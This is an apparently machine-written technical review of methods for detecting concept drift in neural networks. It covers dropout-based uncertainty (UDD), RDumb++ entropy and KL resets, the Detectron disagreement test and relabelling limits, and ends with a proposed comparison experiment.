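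However, $D$ covers only the probes. If a drift affects 1% of inputs, a random set of 100 probes has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 500 probes the chance is below 1%, but averaging still dilutes the change a hundredfold, so the largest individual changes are worth checking too. A change in $D$ also can't be traced directly to particular parameters, because in a large network many combinations of weight changes could alter a prediction in the same way.

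Most published monitors compare predictions for new inputs with predictions for earlier ones instead of using fixed probes, so they can react to changed inputs even if the model is frozen.

### Uncertainty from repeated dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes over the same input give different predictions. Each pass amounts to a draw from a distribution over the weights, and the spread of the predictions reflects parameter uncertainty.

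In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) ran ADWIN on this uncertainty instead of the error rate. Their method, UDD (Uncertainty Drift Detection), averages the class probabilities over 50 passes and computes the entropy of the average. For regression, it uses the variance of 100 predictions.

This entropy reflects ambiguity in the emails as well as uncertainty about the weights. It is 1 bit if half the passes give an email a 0% chance of being spam and half give 100%, and also if every pass gives 50%. A rise in ambiguous emails could therefore set off UDD even if there is little uncertainty about the weights.

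UDD raises alarms without labels. After an alarm, it acquires labels for the most recent 1% of the stream and retrains the network on these examples and the original training data. The network stays frozen between alarms, so ordinary training can't cause a false alarm.

Baier and colleagues measured the accuracy of the alarms on two synthetic streams, Friedman (regression) and Mixed (classification). They compared UDD with KSWIN, which tests each input feature for a change in distribution.

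| Stream | Detector | Mean delay (observations) | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | UDD | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | KSWIN | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | UDD | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | KSWIN | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

UDD was slower but ignored the virtual drifts. The results are little evidence of how either detector responds to changed labels, because the team created both the real and the virtual drifts by changing the distribution of some features. The description leaves open whether the labeling rule also changed. If it didn't, even the "real" drifts changed only $P(X)$. The team also tuned both detectors on a stretch of data that contained one drift.

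The drift times were unknown for ten real data sets, so the team measured only later prediction accuracy. The table averages their Matthews correlation coefficients over the eight classification sets. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| When the network retrained | Average score | Average number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.313 | 0 |
| At KSWIN's strongest alarms | 0.396 | 16 |
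| At random times | 0.445 | 16 |
| At equal intervals | 0.454 | 16 |
| At UDD's alarms | 0.494 | 16 |
| At ADWIN's alarms, using all labels | 0.505 | 40 |

Retraining at equal intervals achieved more than three quarters of UDD's improvement over never retraining, so the timing of UDD's alarms accounts for less than a quarter. UDD came close to ADWIN with far fewer labels, and it had the lowest error of the label-saving strategies on both regression datasets. On the air quality dataset, one of these two, every other strategy did worse than never retraining.

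Dropout is one of several ways to estimate uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) paired five methods with ADWIN on seven real data sets.

### Resets triggered by entropy and KL divergence

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) monitored a ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, as it kept learning without labels. As new images arrived, the model adjusted the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. Over a long stream, such training can make a model confidently wrong. An earlier method, RDumb, therefore restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, while RDumb++ restores them when it detects drift.

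RDumb++ has two versions. One computes the entropy $H$ of the current class probabilities and compares it with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of recent entropies, raising an alarm if

$$\frac{|H-\mu|}{\sigma}>k.$$

The other version applies the same rule to the KL divergence from the current probabilities to a reference for the model's past predictions. Mishra doesn't say how to compute this reference. If it is a running average over many images, and the $C$ classes are about equally common, it will be close to uniform. The KL divergence is then almost exactly $\ln C-H$, and the two versions give the same score. They could differ once the model began to favour a few classes.

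The test used nine streams of a million images each, with blur, fog and other corruptions that kept changing. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three streams for each speed of change.

| Method | Fastest changes | Medium | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.84 | 17.22 | 17.47 | 16.84 |
| RDumb, reset every 1,000 steps | 37.41 | 42.71 | 44.71 | 41.61 |
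| Entropy alarm, full reset | 43.13 | 44.25 | 45.22 | 44.20 |
| KL alarm, full reset | 42.68 | 43.53 | 45.03 | 43.75 |
| Entropy alarm, partial reset | 40.16 | 40.59 | 44.28 | 41.67 |
| KL alarm, partial reset | 43.35 | 37.77 | 43.82 | 41.65 |

Full resets at the alarms raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points, less than the 3 to 5 points Mishra claims in the conclusion. Partial resets, which move the parameters only part of the way back, gained less than 0.1 points on average.

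These figures don't show whether the alarms were accurate, because Mishra reports no delays, false alarms or reset counts. If the scores were Gaussian, the best threshold, $k=2.5$, would trigger a reset about once every 80 steps on a stable stream, roughly 12 times as often as RDumb. Some of the improvement could therefore come from resetting more often. A comparison with the same number of resets at random times, like the one in the UDD study, would show how much the timing of the resets contributes.

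The alarms also don't distinguish changes in the images from changes in the model. A simple modification to RDumb++ would separate the two, because it already stores the original parameters. Running the original and current models on the same images would measure how far adaptation has changed the predictions. Tracking only the original model's predictions over time would show the effect of the new images.

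### Classifiers trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, which checks how easily a model's predictions on new inputs can change without making it worse on familiar ones. Suppose an English spam filter receives 20 Portuguese emails. A second filter could reverse all 20 predictions by changing only the weights for Portuguese words. With 20 new English emails, the same reversals would cause errors on the training data. Frequent disagreement between the two filters therefore suggests that the training data did not determine the original filter's predictions for the new emails. In a Bayesian filter, the weights for the Portuguese words would still have wide posteriors.

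The test has four steps:

1. Take the deployed classifier $f$, its labelled training data $P$ and a small unlabelled sample $Q$ of new inputs.
2. Train a copy of $f$ to predict the training labels correctly while disagreeing with $f$ on $Q$.
3. Remove the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest, up to five copies in total. The share of $Q$ removed is the disagreement rate.
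4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unseen samples from the original source instead of $Q$. Raise an alarm if the rate for $Q$ exceeds the 95th percentile of these rates.

The loss for each copy $g$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell\big(g(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell\big(g(x),f(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{|Q|+1}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\tilde\ell$ is lowest when $g$ spreads its probability evenly over all classes except the one $f$ predicted. The small $\lambda$ gives priority to the training data. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing with $f$ on all of them counts 50/51 as much as classifying one training example correctly.

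Another version compares the entropy of the copies' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions against seven other methods on newly collected images for CIFAR-10's classes (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and heart disease records from different health systems. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of shifted samples that a test detected, for samples of 10 and 50 inputs, with the false alarm rate set to 5%.

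| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 92 | 97 / 100 | 45 / 100 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 | 24 / 82 |
| Test on the base model's class probabilities | 7 / 12 | 16 / 87 | 13 / 46 |
| Best other method for each sample | 33 / 74 | 42 / 89 | 15 / 98 |

These tests measure alarm accuracy directly, with 100 random samples per setting. No single rival method was best throughout. The Detectron did much better than a check of the base model's own probabilities, especially with only ten inputs. But all three main tests used shifts that lowered the base model's accuracy, so they don't show whether the Detectron would also raise an alarm for harmless shifts.

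Using it on a stream would also take some changes. Twenty independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The calibration also depends on the base model, which stayed frozen. If the model kept learning, the operator would have to repeat those 100 calibration rounds, each of which trains up to five copies. The training can be short, since ten batches per copy were enough for almost perfect separation in one CIFAR test with 100 inputs. Training for too long makes the copies disagree on familiar inputs as well.

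In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) replaced the separately trained copies with generated ones. They saved the weights of many trained classifiers and trained a generative model to produce similar weights. They then adjusted this model so that its classifiers would disagree on $Q$ but stay accurate on the original data. Unlike independent Gaussians, the generator can represent correlations between weights. The test evaluates the weights by the predictions they produce.

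Across ten random seeds, the entropy version of Saragih and colleagues' method detected 47%, 93% and 100% of CIFAR shifts with samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. On Camelyon17, it detected 100%, 0% and 24% at the same sample sizes. The original Detectron did much worse in this study than in its own. With 50 inputs, its entropy version detected 50% of CIFAR shifts and no Camelyon17 shifts. Saragih and colleagues attribute the difference to their small network, which classified only about 63% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They tested only networks with fewer than a million parameters. Like the original, their method needs no labels for the new inputs.

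### Relabelled data with unchanged inputs

Suppose 90% of "prize" emails are spam and a frozen filter gives each of them a 90% chance of being spam. The user then changes her mind about most of them, so the spam rate falls to 10% even though the emails stay the same. The filter's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 10%, but the entropy of its predictions stays at 0.47 bits.

No other statistic computed without labels would help, because anything calculated from the new inputs, the frozen model and random draws has the same distribution before and after the relabelling. The chance of an alarm therefore stays at the false alarm rate, which is 5% for the Detectron. The adaptation in RDumb++ doesn't change this, because the model trains only on inputs and its own predictions.

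Baier and colleagues acknowledge this limit but assume that, in most real settings, labels don't shift without some change in the inputs. Basterrech and Woźniak (2022), in *Tracking Changes Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Continual Learning*, claim similarly that a change in $P(X)$ rarely leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ alone. That would make an alarm about inputs more credible, but a change in labels could still raise no alarm. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) includes a plausible counterexample to Baier and colleagues' assumption, a stream of CIFAR-10 images in which a simulated user's interests move from one class to another, such as from planes to horses. If the mix of images stays the same, monitoring a frozen model without labels can't detect this change.

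A change in how common each class is can be easier to detect, because it usually changes the mix of inputs, but the choice of statistic still matters. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters that chose among listed options. The models were frozen and the monitors used no labels. Each stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 shifted ones. When the mix of news topics changed, monitors of confidence, entropy and the models' internal representations detected at most 1% of the shifts. A chi-squared test on how often the model predicted each option detected 95% with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 items. Its false alarm rates were 6% and 10%, against a target of 5%.

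Entropy also did badly on shifts to new kinds of tasks, detecting only 33% and 6% of them, while the highest class probability detected 98% and 97%. Methods that rely on entropy, like RDumb++, may therefore miss some shifts. The predicted-option test would miss the relabelled "prize" emails too, because the frozen filter would keep predicting spam as often as before.

If the filter instead keeps training on the new labels, its predictions on a fixed set of probes will change. For example, its spam probability for a "prize" email falls from 90% to 10% after it adapts, a KL divergence of 1.76 nats. The labels change the predictions by changing the weights, so a parameter monitor could detect the same drift. For this drift, access to labels matters more than whether the monitor tracks parameters or predictions.

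### An experiment to compare them

A fair comparison would run both kinds of monitor on one network while it learns from a labelled stream. The network could be a small image classifier trained with IVON, which gives every weight a mean and a variance. Every 50 batches, one monitor would compute the KL divergence between the current and previous parameter distributions. Another would compute $D$ for the same two versions of the network on 500 fixed probe images. A frozen copy of the network with UDD would represent monitoring without labels. Running ADWIN on the live network's errors would show whether either of the other two monitors that rely on labels is worth the extra work.

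The researchers would set the thresholds on separate streams without drift, so that every monitor had the same false alarm rate. They would then make one change at a time, at random, recorded times, with at least 20 random seeds. The table gives the likely responses.

| Change | Parameter distributions | Predictions on probes | UDD on a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels for the same images | Large | Large if the probes include affected images | None |
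| Unfamiliar images, old labels unchanged | Large | Small if the probes are all old images | Probably large |
| Hidden units rescaled, same function | Large | None | None |
| Higher learning rate | Large | Probably smaller | None |

Detection delays and missed drifts on the relabelled streams would show which monitor is more sensitive, and the last two rows would show how often each raises a false alarm when the network changes but the data does not. To measure how much limited probe coverage hurts detection, the researchers could relabel only one class of images and repeat the test with that class left out of the probes.
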